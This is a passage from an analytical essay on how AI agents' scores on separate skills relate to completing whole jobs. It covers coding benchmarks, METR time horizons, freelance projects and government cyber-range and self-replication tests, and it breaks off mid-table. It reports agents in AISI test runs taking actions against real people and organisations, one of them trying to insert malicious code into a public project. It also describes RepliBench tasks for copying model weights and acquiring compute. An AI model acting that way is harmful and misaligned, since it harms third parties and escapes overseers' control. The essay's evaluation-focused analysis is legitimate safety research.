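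A scaffold can change which abilities a job demands. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that keeps track of things the model can't currently see, so that the model doesn't have to remember they exist. Judging the agent by the model's abilities alone would then underestimate it, but could overestimate it if the scaffold cuts off a long record of the work.

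*Agent psychometrics* (2026) accounts for this by treating the model and the scaffold as separate influences on success at each coding task. It estimates a task's difficulty from the problem statement, the tests, the state of the program and the change that solved the problem, and these details improved the predictions. But a forecaster would not have the solution to a task that has yet to be done.

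### Most constraints met, few plans completed

Many jobs require an agent to satisfy several conditions at once, and the share of conditions it meets can be consistent with almost any success rate on whole jobs. Suppose an agent writes 100 travel plans, each with ten constraints such as a budget, a type of room and a latest arrival time. It meets 900 of the 1,000 constraints, or 90%. If each plan violates one constraint, no plan succeeds. If violations occur independently, about 35 plans succeed. If ten plans violate all ten of their constraints, the other 90 succeed.

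Competing constraints push the success rate towards zero. An agent might book a more expensive hotel to get the right type of room and so exceed the budget. If it then switches to a cheaper hotel further away, it may miss the arrival time. Each correction breaks another constraint, so the plan keeps failing even though it meets nine of its ten constraints.

An early test of language models produced a similar pattern. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that GPT-4 completed only 0.6% of plans on TravelPlanner, a benchmark published in 2024, although it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models later raised the completion rate to about 10%, and adding external programs that checked and criticised the plans raised it to about 65%. These results are historical, since GPT-4 dates from 2023, but they remain useful because the largest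 gain came from adding a checker, which the job needed and the original list of skills had left out.

Press and colleagues had described the same problem in question answering in 2023. They used the term *compositionality gap* for the difference between a model's success on separate sub-questions and its success on the question that combines them. A model might correctly name the country a writer was born in and that country's capital, but fail when asked for the capital of the country where the writer was born. Albayaydh and colleagues report that increasing model size alone did not close the gap.

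Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers from 2023 to 2026 and concluded that models that are good at sub-tasks do not reliably succeed at whole tasks. For instance, models that were good at choosing a single software tool did much worse when they had to keep track of changes over several exchanges. But the review included only papers that analysed errors, proposed categories of failure or questioned a benchmark's validity, and it excluded those that reported only a score, so it was likely to find failures. Many of its figures also come from models that newer ones have long since replaced. The review is therefore better evidence of how combining skills can fail than of how often that happens now.

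More recent models sometimes do better at whole jobs than their results on the separate parts suggest. This happened on the long chains of office subtasks that Wan and colleagues tested, though the grader was lenient and the chains had none of the conflicts of a travel plan. Whether models do better or worse than their separate results suggest seems to depend on the job as well as the model.

Improving one step of a job may not improve the result. Guo and colleagues took recorded runs of an agent doing banking tasks, corrected or spoiled a single step, and let the agent continue. In 12 of the 17 groups of cases, the change on average had no effect on success. Correcting the name of a tool turned one failed run into a success, but not when they repeated the correction. Correcting the text of a plan changed nothing, because the agent then took the same action as before.

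## Software agents, from working parts to paid work

Finding out how many years separate working parts from a working agent requires comparing models over time. For software agents, that comparison begins in 2023, when developers first connected GPT-4 to tools and gave it whole jobs to do.

### The first GPT-4 agents

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model could draft a plan, write short programs and, with extra software, search the web. Within weeks, developers combined these skills in scaffolds such as AutoGPT, which took a goal from the user and prompted GPT-4 for one action after another. In principle, this loop could continue until the agent finished the job.

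*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes early tool-using agents as highly fragile, because one badly formatted command, failed tool call or uncorrected error could derail the rest of the run. WebArena, a benchmark from July 2023, tested agents on 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. METR later found that GPT-4 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes.

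### From first scores to half the tasks

Scores then rose quickly. For each of three agent benchmarks, the table shows the best score at release and a later score above 50%. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix bugs in real programs. OSWorld tests them on ordinary desktop work, such as editing a spreadsheet, which they do by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard.

| Benchmark | First score | Score above 50% | Lag |
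|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14% (July 2023) | 58% (January 2025) | 18 months |
| SWE-bench | 2% (October 2023) | 52% (early 2025) | about 16 months |
| OSWorld | 12% (April 2024) | 61% (September 2025) | 17 months |

These lags are upper limits, because other agents may have passed 50% earlier. They are so similar partly because researchers usually choose tasks just beyond what agents can do at the time, since a new benchmark is most useful when the best agents fail most of it but can do a little.

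Higher standards took longer to reach. On SWE-bench, the best score was about 75% in August 2025, according to a comment on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The commenter noted that the scenario AI 2027 had predicted 85% by the end of that month. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in spring 2026, two and a half years after the first score. On OSWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% in February 2026, just above the 72.4% people scored in the original study 22 months earlier.

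The SWE-bench lag looks shorter than it was because the test changed. The first score covers 2,294 bugs, while the later ones cover SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that people had checked for fairness. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the tasks in this smaller set are still flawed. One reason, according to OpenAI, is that the tests accompanying a bug fix check that particular fix, so they can reject another valid solution. A score of 93.9% is therefore close to the highest an agent could earn by solving the problems. Some of that score may also come from memorization, since the bugs and their fixes were public before developers trained the models.

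### Models, training and scaffolds

Between 2023 and 2026, developers improved the models, trained them on agent tasks and built better scaffolds, usually at the same time, so a rising score alone can't show how much each change contributed.

METR (2026) used runs by five models on 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all with the same scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, passed the tests on 30 tasks (32%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, passed on 63 (66%). Better models alone therefore roughly doubled the success rate in 15 months.

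That comparison can't separate the effect of practice on agent tasks from the effects of other improvements to the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Developers increasingly use this method to teach models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. But they don't release the same model with and without this training, so outsiders can't measure its effect.

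Other experiments hold the model fixed and change the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to SWE-agent, whose developers substantially improved SWE-bench results by redesigning how the model viewed and edited files. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with four models. The baseline agent read a written procedure and tried to follow it. In the alternative, a language model first turned the procedure into a program, which then controlled the order of the steps and called the agent's model only to make the judgments.

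For example, a procedure for medical software might require a privacy agreement with an outside company before the agent sends that company patient data. A model that has read this rule can still send the data before the agreement is in place. In the compiled scaffold, the sending step can't run until the program has confirmed the agreement. The model still has to recognise patient data without help from the scaffold.

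On the benchmark SkillsBench, the compiled scaffolds raised the success rate by 35.7 percentage points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, 20.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 3.5 for GLM-5.2. Much stronger models wrote the scaffolds for the two older models, so those gains probably reflect partly the stronger models' ability. But Claude Opus 5, which is itself a strong model, also improved.

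Dantanarayana and colleagues also measured what share of a procedure's requirements the agents met on 33 tasks, with three runs each. The four models averaged between 26% and 54% when they read the procedure, and 100% with scaffolds that Claude Opus 5 had compiled. This result is less surprising than the gains on SkillsBench, since the scaffold enforces much of what the researchers measured.

Changing the scaffold can therefore matter as much as 15 months of better models, though the two figures come from different benchmarks. It can also help one model ten times as much as another, so a forecaster can't assume that models will rank the same way when a company puts them into its own software.

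Scaffolds also add ways to fail. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models and complete agents from 2025 on everyday requests. Models alone succeeded 8–17% of the time, the best agent 35% and people 69%. But one of the agent systems, AWorld, was so unstable that about 12% of its tasks failed to run at all.

### METR's time horizon

Scores on a benchmark stop being informative once agents solve nearly all of it. METR therefore measures progress by the length of task an agent can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. Skilled people first do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent then attempts each one six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. In simplified form,

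success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so somebody who already knew the code might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

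METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Growth has since been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new set, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

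| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

Extending GPT-5's horizon at the seven-month rate would have given about eight hours by September 2026, roughly a fifth of the actual figure. Cotra, who now works at METR, also guessed too low, even though she knew that growth might have sped up. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March she thought this much too conservative.

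The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they take people instead of measuring it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in these human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the speed of METR's typical person differed from the average by as much as individuals' speeds usually do, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

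### Where failures depart from a constant rate

A 50% success rate is too low for most paid work, so buyers need to know what the horizon implies about higher standards. If agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task, as Ord first assumed, the success rate on a task of length *t* is

0.5^(*t*/*h*).

An agent succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon and a quarter of the time on tasks twice that long. For 99% success, tasks can be no longer than ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 1/69, of the horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of 137 minutes, would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less.

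If GPT-5 failed at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, but METR measured 25, so success falls off sooner than the constant-rate model predicts. METR's own curve, drawn through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons, puts its 99% horizon at only about 30 seconds. Any such 99% figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the answer.

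GPT-5's failures also cluster on particular tasks, as failures did in METR's repeated runs. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a company that gives an agent the same job every day, a 50% horizon therefore often means that the agent will succeed nearly every time or fail nearly every time. A few trial runs on that job would be more informative than the horizon.

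The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can also mean different increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but the assumption roughly held elsewhere. Extending an agent's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the early rise in horizons.

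### From passing tests to acceptable code

A program can check the results of all of METR's original tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update included some tasks that need judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may partly explain why models do worse on tasks that need judgment, because it works best where a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded.

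Even in programming, a test can miss much of what makes work usable. METR first examined this in 2025 by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 large tasks. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers thought none of it was ready to use as written.

METR's 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified had a better design. Four people who maintain three of the benchmark's programs reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They could accept each change or ask for corrections. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

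The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR would report 50%.

On average, the five models passed the tests on 56% of tasks. Maintainers would have accepted their code on about 21%, or 32% after the adjustment. Roughly half of the code that passed was unacceptable even by the standard that human fixes met. Some of it was just untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the bug.

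The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. So METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. However, METR also made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a change come with its own tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be larger or smaller now.

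METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. The share of acceptable code rose more slowly than the share that passed the tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year. But this difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. A forecaster can use the study to lower an estimate of current success but not to predict when the gap will close.

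An earlier METR experiment had a similarly surprising result. In early 2025, when the best models could fix 40–52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. This may be partly because AI-written code can pass its tests and still need checking and rewriting.

### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents' work against the standard a client would apply. According to Epoch AI, it contains 240 real projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. An agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human judges compare it with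 a paid professional's version and count a success only if the agent's version is at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The last figure is about 38 projects, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 21%.

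At that pace the best score doubles every three months, and would pass 50% around the end of 2026. But some of the rise came from improvements that developers can't repeat indefinitely. The newer agents could use more than 30 professional programs in a full desktop environment, and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this loop useful because agents tend to overrate their own work, but it didn't report results with and without the loop.

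The models clearly mattered too. With the same scaffold, Claude Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Claude Opus 4.8. Even this comparison isn't quite clean, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. Fable 5 costs more per word, so the larger budget didn't buy three times as much work.

Time horizons are a poor guide to these results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, slightly longer than the median freelance project, but succeeded on only 4.2% of the projects. Agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer. On work this varied, the type of job matters more than its length. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

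The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted the agent to match the 3.3% success rate that people had given four earlier models. The AI judge then rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice the human figure. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could use it to choose between models, but not to estimate how many clients would accept the work.

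The AI judge was too lenient partly because judging the work requires many of the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around it. Agents are still weak at operating such programs, so the AI judge is least useful where agents make the most mistakes.

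If the standard is professional quality on half of such projects, the integration lag that began with GPT-4 in March 2023 had not ended by mid-2026. Meeting that standard wouldn't mean that agents could replace half of freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. Freelancers also have to find clients, work out what those clients want and adapt when they change their minds.

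### Whole rewrites and everyday changes

Some software jobs that agents finished in 2026 were far larger than anything in these benchmarks. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the directing and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000.

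These are complete jobs on software that people use, so they are stronger evidence than benchmark scores. They are also the largest successes anyone chose to write about, and failed rewrites get less publicity. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in 2025, so Sumner has a stake in the result.

A rewrite also suits agents unusually well. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. They can divide the work into thousands of pieces and check each one. Most programming starts with a less complete description, and often the hard part is deciding what the program should do.

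Google DeepMind's figures cover more ordinary work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The 88% figure is compatible with the rewrites. An engineer supervised the Bun translation, so Google DeepMind would presumably have counted it as steered by a person. The figure also doesn't measure how much help each change needed. A programmer who types one sentence of guidance and one who rewrites half the code may both count as steering. Agents could therefore save a lot of labour even if they made only a small share of changes unaided.

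The success of OpenAI's agents depends heavily on the kind of work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports more mixed results, which OpenAI published in November. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in the software that runs trained models.

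*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with projections of METR's trend. The projected 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. However, the 26.7 hours comes from an index of many benchmark scores converted into a time horizon, not from a METR measurement.

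The 12-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. At a constant failure rate, an agent that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. A likely explanation is that the agent fails some real tasks whatever their length, perhaps because it lacks access to a system or doesn't know what a colleague decided last week. If such tasks made up a fifth of the total, the agent could never reach an 80% success rate, even on jobs that take a person one minute.

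## Safety evaluations of single skills and of whole operations

Governments and AI developers also test whether a model could carry out a harmful operation, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. Most of these tests measure separate skills, so the evaluators have to judge how well the results predict whether the model could complete the whole operation.

### Why evaluators test the parts

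Tests of separate skills are cheaper to repeat and easier to compare than tests of whole operations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, uses 96 isolated cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest need a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest typically need ten years in the field. In a typical task, called *capture the flag*, the model must exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to retrieve hidden text.

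To test a whole attack, AISI uses a *cyber range*, a simulated network where an agent must complete a long series of linked steps. Ranges take much more work to build than tests of single skills. AISI had only two in May 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, who can detect and counter an attack, but warns that this makes a test significantly more complex and expensive.

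Realistic tests can also be hazardous. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents live internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the person reviewing the code rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

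AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access and adding live monitoring.

Mistakes in the test contributed to the incident. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no solution within the intended limits. Long tests offer more opportunities for such mistakes, so an agent's failure on a range may be due more to flaws in the range than to the agent itself.

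Evaluators can't safely test some operations as a whole, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. AISI instead has models write laboratory instructions, scores them, and tests some of them in a laboratory to see whether they are feasible.

### From isolated exercises to whole networks

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level exercises. That autumn, models still could not complete whole attacks. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for the first three of nine stages on one range. Models increasingly completed the easiest of the three but seldom completed the other two.

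The first complete attack came four months later, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model also succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises.

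The table adds later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Cooling Tower is a range that includes industrial equipment.

| Range | Model | Results published | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
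| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that AISI first counted two successes in ten runs for GPT-5.5. With so few runs, such differences mean little. Even the rise from three to six between versions of Mythos Preview could be chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (about 7–65% and 26–88%). But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not.

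Multiplying success rates would have greatly underestimated Mythos Preview's performance on The Last Ones. If every step were as hard as an expert exercise, and the model had one try at each, a 73% success rate would produce one complete run in about 24,000. Mythos Preview completed three in ten, presumably because most steps are easier than that and an agent on a range can retry. Raising the completion rate from 30% to 60% requires raising the average success rate per step, counting retries, from 96.3% to 98.4%, a difference that few component tests could detect.

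By May 2026, isolated exercises could barely measure the best models. AISI's six longest exercises take experts an estimated 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It still failed often on the ranges, even with up to 100 million tokens. Evaluators couldn't have told from its near-perfect scores on isolated exercises alone whether it completed whole attacks rarely or almost always.

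Weaker models also looked closer to the best ones on isolated tasks than on ranges. In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on isolated tasks, but on The Last Ones it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the range. AISI has few ranges, so it treats the range comparison as weaker evidence.

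A range doesn't show whether an agent stopped because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers in Cooling Tower, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Zero Energy was a harder test because it had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times during three days of testing in November. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

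With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). The count for GPT-6 Astra covers only runs that finished, and Constantin mentions a misconfiguration in the test. AISI switched off both models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

### How long the lag was

Models could first solve expert-level exercises in April 2025. The integration lag from that date was about 12 months to one complete attack on a weakly defended network, and about 19 months to consistent success on a better-defended one. Part of the 19 months may be time AISI needed to build and run the test, since GPT-6 Astra was already out in September 2026.

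The lag is much less certain if the standard is success in half of all attempts. Mythos Preview had passed that mark on expert exercises by April 2026, and its newer version passed it on The Last Ones by May. The lag was about a month, or longer if an earlier model had already passed the mark on the exercises.

All of these lags are far shorter than the 13 years between the Urban Challenge and public robotaxi rides. One likely reason is that a better language model can improve every step of an attack at once, without new hardware. The ranges are also easier than a real attack. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and an agent was not penalized for setting off alarms.

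### RepliBench and autonomous replication

AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. It divides this operation into four areas: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that define it), obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. Its simplified tasks include passing an identity check for a financial service and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

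AISI followed progress on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best on the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep them running.

AISI concluded that models were acquiring some of the skills needed for replication but were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. It did not treat the 60% as the chance that a model could replicate. It also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

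That caution was justified, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model succeeds at the four stages 90%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, it completes all four only 7% of the time. If it could never keep a copy running, the fourth stage, its average would still be 55%, but it could not complete the operation.

But 7% would not be reassuring if a model could try repeatedly, because ten independent attempts would give it a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. The 2025 scores are also a poor guide to models of late 2026. The same AISI report found that models struggled with linked cyberattacks, and four months later one of them completed such an attack.

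### Why the errors have unequal costs

A forecaster who discounts component results too heavily will underestimate what a model can do, and discounting them too little has the opposite effect. The two errors may be about equally harmful when planning a product, but in a risk assessment, underestimating can do much more harm than overestimating.

Suppose restricting access to a model would cost a company £2 million and prevent an operation that would cause £100 million of damage. Both figures are invented. If *p* is the chance that the model could complete the operation and someone would use it to do so, the expected damage without restrictions is *p* × £100 million. The company should restrict access whenever *p* is above 2%.

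| True chance | Average damage without restrictions | Cost of restrictions | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10 million | £2 million | £8 million |
| 1% | £1 million | £2 million | £1 million |

An assessor who estimates 1% when the truth is 10% therefore makes a mistake eight times as expensive as one who estimates 10% when the truth is 1%. Now suppose another company is deciding whether to sell an agent that would earn it £2 million if it worked and lose it £2 million if it didn't. It should launch only if the chance of success is above 50%. It should not launch on an estimate of 10%, yet that estimate is five times the probability needed to justify restrictions. The two companies can decide differently without distorting their estimates, because each needs a different probability before it acts.

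The standard for success also differs, because a customer wants an agent that works nearly every time, while an attacker may need only one success. An agent that completes 30% of attacks would succeed at least once in four independent attempts 76% of the time. Defenders can lower that figure if they notice the first failed attempt and block later ones, which is one reason to include defenders in tests.

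An estimate can also become too low after the test, even if nobody releases a new model, because better scaffolds can raise an existing model's success rate. This has happened in other software work, and AISI found the same in cybersecurity. After two weeks of work on the scaffold, one model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. It also needed about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate.

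In the invented example, suppose the chance of harm is 1% with today's scaffold, so restrictions aren't worthwhile. If there is a one-in-four chance that someone will soon build a scaffold that raises it to 20%, the overall chance is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.75%, and the company should restrict access. The 1% estimate was correct on the day of the test but too low for the months the decision covers. The decision to release an open-weight model is permanent, because the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies.

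### Allowing for later improvement

Evaluators can partly allow for such improvements by giving the model more help during the test. AISI lets agents use up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, although it expects results to keep improving beyond that. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tries several scaffolds and reports the success rate of the strongest. Neither method accounts for scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

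With a safety margin, precautions begin at a lower score than the one an evaluator considers dangerous. If a 60% success rate would be dangerous and a better scaffold might add 10 points, precautions should begin at 50%. The margin is hard to choose. Ten points would have covered the gain from AISI's two weeks of work, but not the rise from 30% to 60% between versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

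Repeated tests can catch changes that a margin doesn't cover. AISI tested the newer version of Mythos Preview, which had the same name, and concluded that large gains don't always require a new release. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of isolated tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. An evaluator who tests only once a year could miss most of the period between models succeeding at individual skills and completing a whole operation.

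One objection to large margins is that they cause false alarms. An assessor who assumed in April 2025 that any model able to solve expert exercises could carry out whole attacks would have been wrong for about a year. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still averaged only 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. Restrictions based on that assumption would have kept models from defenders, who use them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Organisations that hear too many false warnings may also ignore correct ones.

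The harm from those false alarms is hard to judge, because a warning that is wrong about one model may be right about the next. AISI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026, and a warning then that the model could break into a network like Zero Energy would have been false, since it failed every attempt. But GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could do it. The July warning would therefore have been useful to an organisation that needs several months to strengthen its network, whereas a warning in December would have come late.

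Evaluators can also limit the harm from false alarms by matching the response to the evidence. When a model does well on isolated skills, they could test it on the whole operation and reserve burdensome restrictions for models that complete it or can't be tested safely. The test needs to be ready in advance. Running Zero Energy costs a few hundred dollars per attempt, but an evaluator who started building a similar range only after seeing the isolated results would wait five months for an answer.

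## Forecasts that allow for integration, and how to set a discount

A forecaster who has seen only a machine's parts can allow for integration by adding months to a date or lowering a probability. The work behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in stating this allowance openly. *AI 2027* describes a possible future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

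To support the scenario, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would have a *superhuman coder*. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

### Seven gaps after a benchmark

Lifland gave most weight to a method called benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks such as speeding up the code that trains a model. The tasks need little background knowledge, and the agent can check its score at any time, so they leave out much of an engineer's job. People typically scored 0.66 after eight hours. The forecasters estimated when an agent would reach 1.5, roughly what the best person could do, and then added the time needed to close seven gaps between that agent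 and a superhuman coder.

The table shows their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose staff made their own estimates. The totals are simple sums.

| Gap | What the agent must also do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
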